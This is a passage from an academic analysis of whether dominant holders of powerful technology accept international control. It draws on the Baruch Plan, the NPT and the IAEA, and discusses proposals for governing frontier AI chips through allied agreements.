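The first two explanations depend on how many parties hold the technology or how many governments must consent. A third group of scholars focuses more on what the rules contain, and thinks a dominant holder will willingly found a control regime, with or without a rival, provided the rules restrict other states.

In the earlier example, the state that expected four years alone signed because accepting limits on itself was worth 40 units over 20 years, while racing was worth −24. If it can also spend 2 of its 10 units a year on keeping others out, it delays the rival from year four to year 12. It then gains 8 × 12 = 96 units during the longer monopoly and loses 4 × 8 = 32 during the race, for a total of 64. That is more than the 40 units from limiting itself, so the state now prefers a regime that restricts others but not itself.

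Anyone counting regimes would record one that binds everyone except the holder as a success under monopoly, and so as evidence against the first view, even though the holder has accepted no limits. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty partly fits this description, because it lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to the rest.

Other states may sign because they fear their neighbours more than the holder. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), a set of reviews of research on the spread of nuclear weapons, the historian Hal Brands takes this point from a 2015 article by Coe and Vaynman. A government gives up the bomb more readily if it expects the great powers to stop its rivals from getting one. Such a government benefits from a strong holder that polices everyone else.

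### Stopping the spread as a lasting aim

The historian Francis Gavin makes the most ambitious historical case for this view in *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015). He argues that since 1945 the United States has worked to slow, halt and reverse the spread of nuclear weapons, and to limit the damage where it failed. Historians usually describe postwar American strategy as containing communism and building an open world economy. Gavin adds inhibition as a third aim, with its own motives of protection from nuclear attack and freedom to act abroad.

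To keep other countries from getting the bomb, the United States used tools that scholars had seldom connected. Treaties and norms made it more damaging to be seen seeking a bomb. Alliances and promises of protection reduced friendly governments' need for one, and sanctions and threats of preventive attack put pressure on those that went ahead anyway. Washington used these methods on friends as well as enemies. It denied Britain and Canada access to the weapon after the war, although both had contributed research and scientists to the wartime project.

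The list in Anderson and Bell (2023) also includes sabotage and, more surprisingly, the American nuclear arsenal. An ally that starts to doubt American protection may want its own bomb. A holder can therefore argue that limits on its weapons would encourage others to build theirs. This argument is convenient for the holder, but it could still be true. Anderson and Bell also point out that an alliance that reassures friends can frighten enemies into seeking the bomb.

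Gavin's account conflicts with the idea that holders control a technology for everyone's benefit. Discussing American efforts to keep Iran from the bomb, he writes that public goods and global security "may be welcome by-products" but do not drive the policy. On this reading, the United States supported the regime because it wanted to act without facing another nuclear state.

Several reviewers in the 2017 forum thought Gavin and others had made the policy look more consistent than it was. Brands quotes Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, who said of Pakistan's nuclear programme that Washington still objected but would set the matter aside for the time being. American officials first tried to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from building weapons. When that failed, they pressed all three to hide what they had and not to test it.

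The historian Leopoldo Nuti raised a more serious difficulty. He argued that American priorities shifted markedly from containment towards non-proliferation because the Soviet Union gradually achieved parity. If he is right, having an equal rival helps explain even the rules that holders wrote for other states.

Scholars also disagree about how free the weaker states were to choose. In the conventional account, the non-proliferation treaty was a "grand bargain" in which states without the bomb agreed not to acquire it in return for civilian nuclear help and a promise of disarmament. Gavin (2019), in *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age*, thinks newer research on American pressure has done much to undermine this account. Coe and Vaynman, however, argue that collusion between great powers works only if most states comply voluntarily. The two positions are compatible if pressure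 mattered mainly in the few countries that seriously wanted a bomb.

Inhibition also placed obligations on the United States. The United States stayed free to decide about its own weapons partly by promising to defend allies, and such a promise can draw the state that makes it into a war.

### When a leading state does bind itself

*After Victory* (Ikenberry, 2000) examines that trade by studying how the winners of major wars have tried to build a lasting order. The political scientist John Ikenberry argues that a victorious state can dominate the others, abandon them to their disputes, or use its temporary advantage to set up rules that they will accept. Weaker states fear both domination and abandonment, so they will commit themselves to an order only if the leader credibly commits itself too. The leader therefore limits how it uses its power and in return gets their lasting consent.

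Ikenberry compares the arrangement to a constitution, which limits what the winner of an election can do. The losers can accept defeat because they do not lose everything.

Another invented example illustrates when a leader gains from shared institutions. Suppose the leader looks 20 years ahead. Without shared institutions, it gets 10 units a year while it leads and 1 a year afterwards, when others write the rules. With them, it gets 7 a year while it leads. Afterwards, it still gets 7 a year if the institutions survive its decline, but only 1 if they do not.

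| Years the leader expects to stay ahead | Free hand | Institutions that last | Institutions that collapse | Chance of lasting needed to make them worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65 | 140 | 50 | 17% |
| 10 | 110 | 140 | 80 | 50% |
| 15 | 155 | 140 | 110 | never worthwhile |

A leader that expects to decline soon therefore has the most to gain by binding itself. But weaker states can foresee the decline too, and Ikenberry asks why they would not wait for better terms. His answer is that the further ahead the leader is, the more short-term gains it can give up, and the more the others need protection now. The bargain is thus easiest to strike when a state is far ahead but doubts that it will stay there, which is nearly the opposite of the claim that control needs parity.

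Ikenberry's other condition is democracy. Outsiders can see how a democratic government makes its decisions and can lobby it, so its promises are more believable. In 1815 Britain tried to bind Europe's powers together, but most were not democracies and could not make credible commitments. Ikenberry thinks a deal was within reach in 1919 and blames its failure largely on President Wilson's stubbornness and on missed opportunities. The fullest version of such a settlement came after 1945, when the United States helped to found the United Nations, NATO and the institutions that governed money and trade.

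Ikenberry's best evidence is that the American postwar order outlasted the Soviet threat. Many scholars expected NATO to weaken after the Cold War because they thought a common enemy held alliances together. Ikenberry (1998), in *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, argues that they overlooked how institutions bind their members. However, allies might have stayed for American protection without believing that NATO restrained the United States. Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised much of Ikenberry's book but doubted that such institutions limit a dominant state's power. Ikenberry concedes that the United States tried to lock other states into these institutions while leaving itself as free as it could.

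None of the post-war institutions that Ikenberry lists restricted which weapons the United States could build. In his theory, a dominant state can have reasons to limit itself, but the limits he describes mostly concern its dealings with allies. A holder has most reason to accept similar limits on a technology when it needs something that other states can refuse to provide, such as materials, money or bases. His emphasis on democracy also suggests that the United States could more easily make a binding agreement with its allies than with China.

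### An alliance to control AI

Two proposals for frontier AI start from such an alliance. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) takes its name from Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. Members would commit to regulating their own frontier AI, sharing its benefits (especially with poorer members), and together keeping high-risk systems away from states outside the agreement. The United States and its allies could enforce these commitments because they make nearly all the advanced chips.

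Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes three steps. Governments would first require companies to report and assess the risks of the largest training runs. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would then turn these national rules into common standards and check compliance. Finally, members of a "Secure Chips Agreement" would refuse to export large quantities of the best chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant.

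Chips suit this purpose because they go out of date within a few years, so a country cannot stockpile enough to escape the rules. Many steps in making advanced chips also depend on one to three companies, while each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide. Belfield thinks reports from six firms would be enough to start a registry of who owns the best chips.

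The last part of the plan is a partnership between the American government, its allies and the leading companies to jointly train the largest models. Belfield compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies shared costs but the United States had first access and the greatest benefit. The American government would probably make the decisions and consult the others. Allies could object or leave, with some leverage because the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea control important steps in chip production. Belfield doubts that they could credibly threaten to build a rival project, since the East Asian allies rely on American protection.

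The partnership would exclude China because of the risk of espionage. It could still share evidence about its training runs with Beijing, which Belfield hopes would calm fears of a surprise. O'Keefe leaves open whether non-democracies could join Chips for Peace.

Both plans formally bind the United States, but the other members may find it harder to enforce the rules against it than against each other. O'Keefe expects the most influential members, including the United States, to use intelligence, law enforcement and diplomacy to correct lapses elsewhere, and the agreement would cut off countries that broke the rules. If the United States broke them, its allies could threaten to withhold chips or machines, but they rely on it for defense. O'Keefe also admits that governments may find it harder to regulate AI they develop themselves than AI that companies develop.

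American policy has since removed one of Belfield's starting points. When he wrote in September 2024, American companies had to notify the government of their largest training runs. NIPP describes how the next administration dismantled the earlier rules so that the United States could move faster. There was no international agreement requiring it to keep them.

Israel and Qatar joined Pax Silica, an American-led coalition to secure AI supply chains, within 48 hours of each other in January 2026, according to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon*.

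### Is it fair to the countries outside?

Hatz notes that proposals built on a club of advanced states risk dividing the world into ranks, a criticism that many have also made of the nuclear rules. Belfield accepts that critics could call his proposed Secure Chips Agreement arrogant, and that large buyers of chips such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it. He replies that American export controls already shut some countries out altogether, whereas his agreement would let them back in if they met the standards, and that it would cover less than 1 per cent of high-end chips.

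This is a reasonable answer for a country that the controls already exclude, but a weak one for a country that can buy chips today and would have to accept inspections to keep buying them. It also does not explain why those who wrote the standards should be the ones who keep the most powerful systems.

O'Keefe relies more on compensation. He acknowledges that many in poorer countries think the IAEA's programmes for sharing nuclear benefits have fallen short, and he wants the recipients to shape the offer. It might include cheap access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing capacity or cash. But he warns that a country could take the chips and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and then leave the regime. Members can withdraw access to a model at any time, which makes it safe to offer but leaves the recipient dependent on them.

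The motive for sharing may also matter to recipients. *Sharing the AI Windfall* explains that a leading state might share benefits to persuade other countries to join a safety agreement, or to secure its own lead so that it has time to work on safety. A country that suspects the second motive has reason to ask for more.

A country without the technology may also have an alternative to joining a Western-led regime. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which NIPP sees as a deliberate rival to Western institutions. If the two sides compete for members, countries outside both could bargain for better terms, as India did with its reactor suppliers.

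### What each view predicts

| View | One holder | Two or three holders | Many holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement waits for a second holder | The holder accepts no limits | Mutual limits become possible, especially near parity | Mutual limits remain possible |
| Fewer parties agree more easily | One state can pay for a regime alone | Agreement is likely if they share the benefit | Agreement is hard without rewards for joining |
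| Rules bind everyone else | The holder makes rules for others | Holders cooperate to keep others out | Holders have little left to protect |
| A leader binds itself to win consent (Ikenberry) | The holder limits itself if it needs others and expects to decline | A smaller gap makes the bargain harder | No state is strong enough to offer it |

These predictions part on five points that the historical cases can help to settle.

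1. Will a sole holder give a technology up? The small-numbers view allows for a genuine offer from the United States between 1945 and 1949. The other two lead one to expect a refusal, or an offer whose terms preserved the American lead.
2. Did a second holder make the nuclear rules possible? If so, American policy should change as Soviet power grows. If Gavin is right, the effort to stop the bomb from spreading should begin before the Soviet test and continue after it.
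3. Do holders accept limits only on what they do not want? For Antarctica, outer space and the seabed, it matters whether any government dropped a plan that it had seriously meant to carry out.
4. Will a steward hand over control it could keep? Ikenberry's theory suggests that it might, to stop others from leaving. The American government's role in satellites and internet naming tests this.
5. Can users govern a service they depend on? Banks own and run SWIFT, but the United States has still managed to use it for its own purposes.

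## Would a sole holder give the technology up? The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until August 1949, and in June 1946 its government offered to give them up. The offer counts against the simple claim that a sole holder has no reason to negotiate. It does not show that American officials would have given up their bombs, because their plan left that step until the end and the talks broke down long before then.

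### How American officials came to make an offer

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace the idea of international control to 1944, before anyone had tested a bomb. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Churchill that May and Roosevelt that August. He warned them of a postwar arms race and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the project and open talks on joint control. Churchill thought Bohr "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens. Bohr believed he had made an impression on Roosevelt, but Roosevelt mainly concluded that Bohr might be a security risk.

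Two senior science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had more influence. In September 1944 they told Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, that other countries could catch up within about four years and that the United States could not monopolize the raw materials. They wanted to share the science, keep manufacturing methods secret, and have an international body conduct inspections. In November 1945 Bush proposed doing this in stages, the last of which would convert American bombs to peaceful uses. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, had expected the bomb to help him bargain with the Soviet Union. When it did not, he took up a modified version of Bush's plan.

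These men had a self-interested reason to bargain, since they thought the American lead would be short. According to Wu's study for Congress, *The Baruch Plan* (1972), President Truman expressed the same belief in an October 1945 speech, stating the principle that no nation could keep a monopoly of atomic weapons for long.

That December in Moscow, the Soviet Union agreed to the creation of a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. The Americans got a promise that the commission would work in stages, and in return agreed that it would answer on security matters to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. The later talks broke down largely over the stages and the veto.

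### Why inspection alone would fail

Byrnes now needed a policy to put before the commission. In January 1946 he appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which took advice from a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of a public power corporation. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, wrote most of the consultants' report. The State Department published it in March.

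The consultants rejected the obvious scheme, in which every country would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check. Their main reason was that a country that wants electricity and a country that wants bombs do much the same work for most of the way, mining the same ore and running similar plants. An inspector who found nothing wrong at a plant would still have to judge what its owners meant to do with the product, and would face the same problem at every stage from the mine onwards.

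The consultants also doubted that anyone could staff such a system. It would need a large force of foreign inspectors, which they thought Americans would resent as much as anyone. The inspectors would have to be good enough scientists to keep up with a changing field, but few good scientists would want to do police work. And as long as countries ran their own plants, each would suspect the others of preparing to convert theirs to making bombs, which would give it a motive to start a secret programme.

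They proposed an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, that would own all uranium and thorium mines and refineries worldwide, along with the plants that produce bomb material. Countries could run less dangerous facilities, such as small research reactors, under licence. Inspectors would no longer have to guess at a country's intentions, because running its own uranium mine would itself break the agreement. The Authority would also do research, including research on weapons, to attract capable staff and stay ahead of anyone trying to cheat.

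Two technical assumptions behind this did not hold up. According to *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a Los Alamos account (Summerscales, 2026), experts in 1946 thought uranium ore was rare enough to control, but by the 1950s it had proved much more abundant. The consultants also hoped to "denature" nuclear fuel by adding a substance that would make it unusable in bombs but not in power stations. They knew a determined country might reverse the process, and nobody has since made it work as they hoped. Without it, the line between safe and dangerous plants would have been much harder to draw.

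The Authority also could not physically stop a government from seizing the plants on its territory. The consultants planned to spread plants among countries so that no seizure would bring a great advantage. They estimated that a government that seized its plants would then need about a year to make a significant number of bombs, which would give other countries time to attack with conventional weapons. Acheson and Conant therefore described the plan as a warning device. Even as designed, it depended on other states being willing to go to war.

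### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's reply

In March 1946 Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to represent the United States on the commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants' report. The American plan he presented on 14 June kept the Authority but made several changes. After mining interests objected to international ownership, he gave the Authority looser control over mines. He wanted swift and certain punishment for any country that broke the rules, with no veto for permanent members of the Security Council. The Authority would begin with a survey of raw materials, including the Soviet Union's, and the United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working.

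The proposal on the veto reversed American policy. A year earlier, when governments were drafting the UN Charter, American officials had insisted on a veto because they would not let other countries order American troops into a war.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a proposal that put the ban first. States would agree not to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy existing ones within three months of the agreement taking effect. Each would punish violators under its own laws. Two committees would work out how to exchange scientific information and how to ensure compliance, and the veto would stay. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians think Moscow expected a refusal and made the proposal for propaganda, and perhaps to learn about the American programme.

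### Who would have to go first

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning | Authority surveys uranium and thorium in every country | States ban the making and use of atomic weapons |
| Middle | Authority takes over mines and plants by stages | United States destroys its bombs |
| End | United States gives up its bombs | States agree on how to check compliance |
| Position if the process stops halfway | United States has its bombs and knows where the Soviet ore is | United States has no bombs and nobody can check Soviet work |

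The bottom row explains most of the quarrel. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side would gain 10 from a completed agreement, and that the side that goes first would lose 30 if the other then stopped. Going first is worthwhile only if the other side is more than 75 per cent likely to finish. The side that goes second has little to lose, so it can sign even if that chance is much lower. Each government could therefore sincerely prefer its own sequence and see the other's as a trap.

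If both sides had owned bombs, they could have taken turns destroying a few at a time. The loss from a broken promise might then have been 3 instead of 30, and a 23 per cent chance that the other side would keep its promise would have been enough. This was impossible in 1946 because only the United States had bombs.

Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, made the Soviet case to Truman in July 1946. The Soviet Union, he wrote, had "only two cards which she can use in negotiating with us": American ignorance of how far Soviet research had progressed and of how much uranium and thorium the Soviets had. Baruch's plan asked Moscow to reveal both at once, after which the Americans would decide whether to continue. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* asked why the United States could go on making bombs for most of the process.

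American officials had a serious argument against giving up the bomb right away. By April 1946 the Army had discharged nearly 7 million people, while the Soviet Union had kept much larger forces. Bush argued that the United States now depended on the bomb, so giving it up in one step would leave the Soviets stronger. Truman told Baruch in July 1946 not to "throw away our gun" until the rest of the world could not arm.

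The United States never told the Soviet side when it would give up its bombs. The consultants who drafted the American plan had not wanted to write about stages of the transition, because they thought it would signal distrust, and added a section only when Acheson's committee insisted. In his covering letter, Acheson wrote that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when the proposed international Authority began work, and that the government would decide the date later. The American delegation promised only to dispose of the weapons once effective safeguards were in place.

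The American stockpile was also smaller than almost anyone thought. Zaidi and Dafoe put it at about seven bombs at the end of 1946, although a war plan from that January had assumed 196. Truman was shocked when he learned in 1947 how few there were. The main things the United States had to give up were its factories and the experience of running them.

### The vote, and the law that shut out Britain

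On 31 December 1946 the commission approved a report based mostly on the American plan, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history page, the Soviet Union said it abstained because the plan did not prohibit the bomb. The abstentions could not block the report, but the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council, which sent it back for more work in March 1947. By then the plan had no realistic chance of being adopted. Debate went on, and in 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving the commission's reports.

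While Baruch was negotiating, Congress tightened the monopoly. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 barred American officials from sharing information about industrial uses of atomic energy with any foreign country until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The ban covered Britain, although Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed in 1944 that the two countries would keep collaborating fully after the war. Truman had told the British in April 1946 that he took American obligations to cover only basic science, and the Act now ruled out anything more.

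Congress did leave room for a wider agreement by providing, in another section of the Act, that any treaty on international control would override the domestic law. A foreign government could read the Act as preparation for international control or as a way of keeping the monopoly until such control began. Wu thinks the Act may have raised doubts abroad about American sincerity.

### How long the lead would last, and the uranium purchases

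In 1945 Bush and Conant expected the Soviet Union to need three or four years to build a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime project, estimated 20 years. Conant called that figure "highly unsafe". The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

In the earlier example, the state's decision on whether to sign changed when it expected to be the sole holder for about 8.6 years. The United States was the sole holder in both forecasts, but Bush and Conant's estimate was well below that threshold and gave it a reason to bargain, while Groves's was well above it and gave it a reason to wait.

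Groves won the argument inside the government. He controlled the secret information, so he could dismiss critics by pointing out what they did not know. Zaidi and Dafoe credit him directly with Truman's belief, by early 1946, that the monopoly would last a long time. In one set of war plans, military planners assumed that it would probably last until 1956.

Groves was confident partly because the United States and Britain were secretly buying up the world's uranium through the Combined Development Trust. In September 1944 he predicted that the Trust could control 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore by the end of the war, and in December 1945 he claimed that it controlled 97 per cent of world uranium output. The richest ore came from the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, which officials had removed from maps. Summerscales notes that the United States kept control of the mine after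 the war to deny its ore to the Soviet Union, even after better enrichment methods had made the West less dependent on it.

The Trust is the main international arrangement formed during the monopoly to control the technology. It fits the view that holders readily make rules for everyone else. It had two partners, worked in secret, and restricted what other countries could get without limiting what the United States could build. It also fits the view that small groups act more easily, since two governments could afford the purchases without help.

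American diplomats were publicly proposing that an international body control the world's uranium while their own government was quietly buying it, and some officials feared that the negotiations would expose the purchases. The purchases also failed to achieve their purpose. Groves had thought that the Soviet Union would need a revolution in extraction methods to use its own low-grade ore quickly, but it obtained enough uranium for a bomb 16 years earlier than he had forecast.

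### Four explanations of the failure

Some evidence suggests that the monopoly itself hindered agreement. Williams (2005), in *The Quick and the Dead*, quotes Baruch's view that the United States could get what it wanted by insisting, because "we've got it and they haven't". Zaidi and Dafoe report that Baruch's team would rather have had no agreement and years of American superiority than make further concessions. The monopoly also made it hard to devise steps that were equally risky for both sides.

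But the monopoly cannot by itself explain why American interest in control was growing in the autumn of 1945 and had largely gone by the summer of 1946, because the United States held it throughout. Groves's longer forecast may explain part of the change, and Soviet-American relations explain more. In early 1946 the press reported Soviet atomic spying in Canada, Soviet troops missed a deadline to leave Iran, and the diplomat George Kennan sent a telegram from Moscow arguing that Soviet policy was inherently expansionist. Truman became convinced that concessions would not work. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 his administration was negotiating only for propaganda, so it may already have given up on an agreement when Baruch made his offer.

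The consultants' report is therefore the best evidence of a sincere offer. Its drafters seem to have believed that their plan could work, but they were advisers and could not commit the government.

Soviet leaders had their own reasons for distrust. The United States and its allies had a majority in the United Nations, and Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected the United States to control any international authority in practice. Inspectors might also reveal targets for an attack, the same conflict between monitoring and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

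Stalin may have made all this irrelevant by launching a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (2020), the historian David Holloway uses cables from Stalin's files to follow what happened next. In October 1946 Skobel'tsyn warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. On 7 November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, suggested proposing permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin agreed two days later.

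Holloway reads this apparent concession as an attempt to present a reasonable alternative while denying the United States any political benefit from its monopoly. The Soviet Union would still have had its veto in the Security Council. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* reports that a November 1948 directive told Soviet delegates that production quotas were useless without a ban on the weapons. Forty years after the talks, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. His recollection is not strong evidence after so long, but it is consistent with when the programme began.

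Confusion on the American side made agreement harder. Baruch fought hardest over the veto, although Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all saw that it hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond, by war if necessary, whatever happened in the Security Council. In 1947 the Soviet Union suggested that the control body could decide some matters by majority vote. Bernhard Bechhoefer, who had worked on arms control at the State Department, thought this could have shifted the argument to less sensitive issues, but the United States did not pursue it.

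Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that there were more causes than it needed. They doubt that clearer and better informed policy would have saved the talks, and think that only very different circumstances could have. They list five:

- The Soviet Union accepts a junior place in the world, perhaps because Stalin dies in 1945.
- The two powers have fewer conflicting interests in Europe and Asia.
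- They are at parity in both conventional and nuclear forces, which makes an even exchange easier to find.
- Their leaders care far more about the long-term danger of an arms race.
- The United States stops the Soviet programme by force or threats.

Parity is only one of these, and their version of it includes conventional forces as well as bombs. In the last case, the monopoly would have continued and the American government would have dictated terms.

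### What would settle the question

The Soviet test is a crude check on the loosest version of the claim, which requires only a second holder. The test did not revive the talks. In November 1949, less than three months later, the UN General Assembly agreed to suspend the commission's work, and the United States went on to develop the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. A second holder may still have been necessary for later agreements, but having one was not enough to produce an agreement. The test does not count against the stricter versions, because the United States remained far ahead.

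The case provides less evidence about whether a sole holder would give up its technology, because the Soviet Union never accepted the terms and it is impossible to know what Truman would have done if Stalin had agreed. If Stalin would have refused any terms, the failure is evidence about a potential holder determined to catch up. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that this is a single case whose outcome one large shock could have changed, and that historians know much more about the American side than the Soviet one.

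A Soviet record from before August 1949 in which Stalin considered terms for stopping his programme would help answer this question. So would an American record of what the government planned to do if the Soviet Union accepted its proposal, such as a date for ending bomb production or a private decision never to end it. Truman's remark about the gun is consistent with either plan, because he only ruled out disarming before the rest of the world was under control.

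Even those records would explain only the American case. To learn about sole holders in general, researchers would need another state that alone had a decisive weapon and faced a rival willing to accept its terms, and there has not yet been one.

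## Did the nuclear non-proliferation rules need a second holder?

Every lasting rule against the spread of nuclear weapons was made after the American monopoly ended, which fits the view that control has to wait for a second holder. But the first Soviet test, in 1949, initially led Washington to relax its own restrictions. In December 1953, when three states had the bomb, President Eisenhower proposed at the United Nations that the nuclear powers share their technology for peaceful uses, a policy he called "Atoms for Peace". The treaty that forbade most countries to build the bomb came in 1968, 19 years after the Soviet test.

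The table again counts only states that had openly tested a bomb. It uses Sechser's dates from *Sharing the Bomb*, which are 1949 for the Soviet Union, 1952 for Britain, 1960 for France and 1964 for China.

| Step | Date | Holders | Whom it restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms for Peace speech | December 1953 | 3 | Nobody |
| IAEA statute takes effect | July 1957 | 3 | States that got help through the agency |
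| Irish resolution at the UN | December 1961 | 4 | Nobody in law |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | August 1963 | 4 | Its members, including three holders |
| Identical American and Soviet treaty drafts | August 1967 | 5 | Nobody yet |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opens for signature | July 1968 | 5 | Mainly states without the bomb |
| NPT takes effect | March 1970 | 5 | The same |
| First American-Soviet arms limits (SALT I) | May 1972 | 5 | The two largest holders |
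| Nuclear suppliers first meet in London | 1975 | 6 | Exporters, and through them buyers |

India became the sixth holder with its 1974 test. The rules became stricter as the number of holders doubled, which fits poorly with the idea that extra parties make agreement harder. However, two governments did most of the bargaining throughout.

### Sharing first, safeguards second

In *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019), Jeff Colgan and Nicholas Miller explain why Washington abandoned the secrecy of its 1946 law. They treat each superpower as the head of a hierarchy of client states whose loyalty it wanted to keep. Soviet propaganda embarrassed Washington over the way it treated its clients, a tactic Colgan and Miller call competitive shaming. Washington responded with Atoms for Peace, which was meant to strengthen the loyalty of existing clients and attract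 new ones. Moscow then tried to outdo it with its own sharing programme.

By the mid-1950s both superpowers were giving their clients nuclear technology that might let them build their own bombs and stop obeying. They therefore cooperated on the IAEA, which could place safeguards on this assistance. In Colgan and Miller's account, each superpower wanted to protect its authority over its own clients.

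If this is right, the IAEA would not have formed without a second holder. A sole holder could keep its technology secret without losing clients, who had nowhere else to go. Once a rival was offering reactors, the United States lost influence by keeping its technology secret, and the competition to share created the danger that safeguards were meant to contain. The two arsenals were not at parity, since by common estimates the American one was about eight times the size of the Soviet one in 1957.

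The agency's founders do not seem to have thought of it mainly as a barrier to new nuclear states. The historian Elisabeth Roehrlich, who contributed to the 2017 review forum, examined the records of the 1956 conference on its statute. The word "proliferation" appears once in their hundreds of pages, in a complaint about paperwork. American officials were blunter in private. Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, told colleagues that year that the priority was to "prevent, retard, or minimize" weapons programmes in other countries.

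### Why it took until 1968

Ireland had been pressing the UN General Assembly since 1958 to act against the spread of the bomb. In December 1961 the Assembly unanimously called on states with nuclear weapons not to hand over control of them, and on states without them not to make or acquire any. These two commitments are the core of the later treaty, and all four states that then had nuclear weapons could accept them.

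They disagreed about Germany. In the late 1950s, after a series of crises in NATO, the Eisenhower administration began placing American nuclear weapons with its European allies. Leopoldo Nuti, another reviewer in the forum, recounts that a congressional committee inspected the bases in 1960 and found American control over some of the weapons dangerously weak. Washington also proposed the multilateral force, a NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles and crewed by several countries. To Moscow, the fleet looked like a way to give West Germany some control over nuclear weapons. Nuti quotes a Soviet diplomat who said that the treaty was "directed against the FRG", meaning West Germany, and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious tension by comparison.

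Serious negotiations began in Geneva in 1965, and the United States gave up the multilateral force. On 24 August 1967 the American and Soviet delegations submitted separate but identical drafts of a treaty. They left the article on inspections blank because they had not agreed whether Euratom, the atomic energy community of six West European states, could keep inspecting its own members.

### What each side promised

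The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states meet this definition, and no state that first tested after that date can qualify.

| Article | Who is bound | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| I | The five nuclear-weapon states | They may not transfer nuclear weapons or control over them to anyone, or help a state without the bomb to make one |
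| II | All other members | They may not receive, make or seek help in making nuclear weapons |
| III | All other members, and every exporter | Members without the bomb accept IAEA safeguards on their civilian nuclear material, and all members sell them nuclear material and key equipment only under safeguards |
| IV | All members | Each has a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and those able to help others with it should do so |
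| VI | All members, in practice the five | They negotiate "in good faith" to end the arms race and disarm |
| X | All members | A state may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and a conference after 25 years decides whether to extend the treaty |

Article I is the treaty's only firm limit on the holders, and it concerns what they do with other countries. The United States gave up the multilateral force, and both superpowers gave up the option of arming a favoured ally, which each had valued. But the treaty left them free to build as many weapons as they liked, and the United States kept its own weapons in Europe because it had not given up control of them.

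The states without weapons won better terms between the first joint draft and the final text. The draft of August 1967 mentioned disarmament only as a hope in the preamble, and the treaty was to last forever. Mexico proposed an obligation to negotiate on disarmament, which became Article VI. Other governments, including those of Italy and West Germany, did not want to renounce the bomb permanently without knowing how the bargain would turn out, so the final text set a 25-year term and a review conference after five years, which members could repeat. In December 1967, American and British leaders also offered to open their countries' civilian nuclear plants to IAEA inspection, in response to complaints that inspection would burden only the countries without weapons.

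*Into the bargain*, a thesis on the nuclear diplomacy of 1958 to 1970, attributes these gains to the superpowers' need for wide consent, the early failures of the talks, and parallel negotiations for a nuclear-free zone in Latin America. On this account, American-Soviet cooperation was necessary but not sufficient.

Some of the gains came to little in practice. Article V promised members the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, such as for digging canals, without charging them for research, but nobody ever used it. Article VI, which commits members to negotiate on disarmament, has no deadline. By common estimates, the two superpowers had about 39,000 warheads when they signed. Carl Robichaud, who runs nuclear risk grants at Longview Philanthropy, writes in the magazine Asterisk that they were still aiming 57,000 at each other when the Cold War ended.

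### Bribes, threats and exclusion

Other states need a reason to sign a treaty with such uneven terms. *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier, 2008) models the spread of the bomb as many separate arms races between neighbours. If only one of two rivals builds the bomb, it gains z − c and its neighbour loses z, where z is the intensity of the rivalry and c is the cost of the weapons. If both build, each loses c, and if neither does, both get zero.

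Whatever its rival does, a state is better off by z − c if it arms. The nuclear powers can offer a reward a for joining the treaty and threaten a penalty d for staying out. The state joins if

a + d ≥ z − c

If, using invented values, weapons cost 4, the treaty's benefits are worth 2 and exclusion does 3 units of harm, the treaty offsets a temptation of up to 5.

| Rivalry (z) | Gain from arming | What it takes to bring the state in | Verdier's examples |
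|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | Nothing beyond the treaty | Mexico, Senegal |
| 10 | 6 | A bit more, such as an alliance or a private threat | South Korea, Taiwan |
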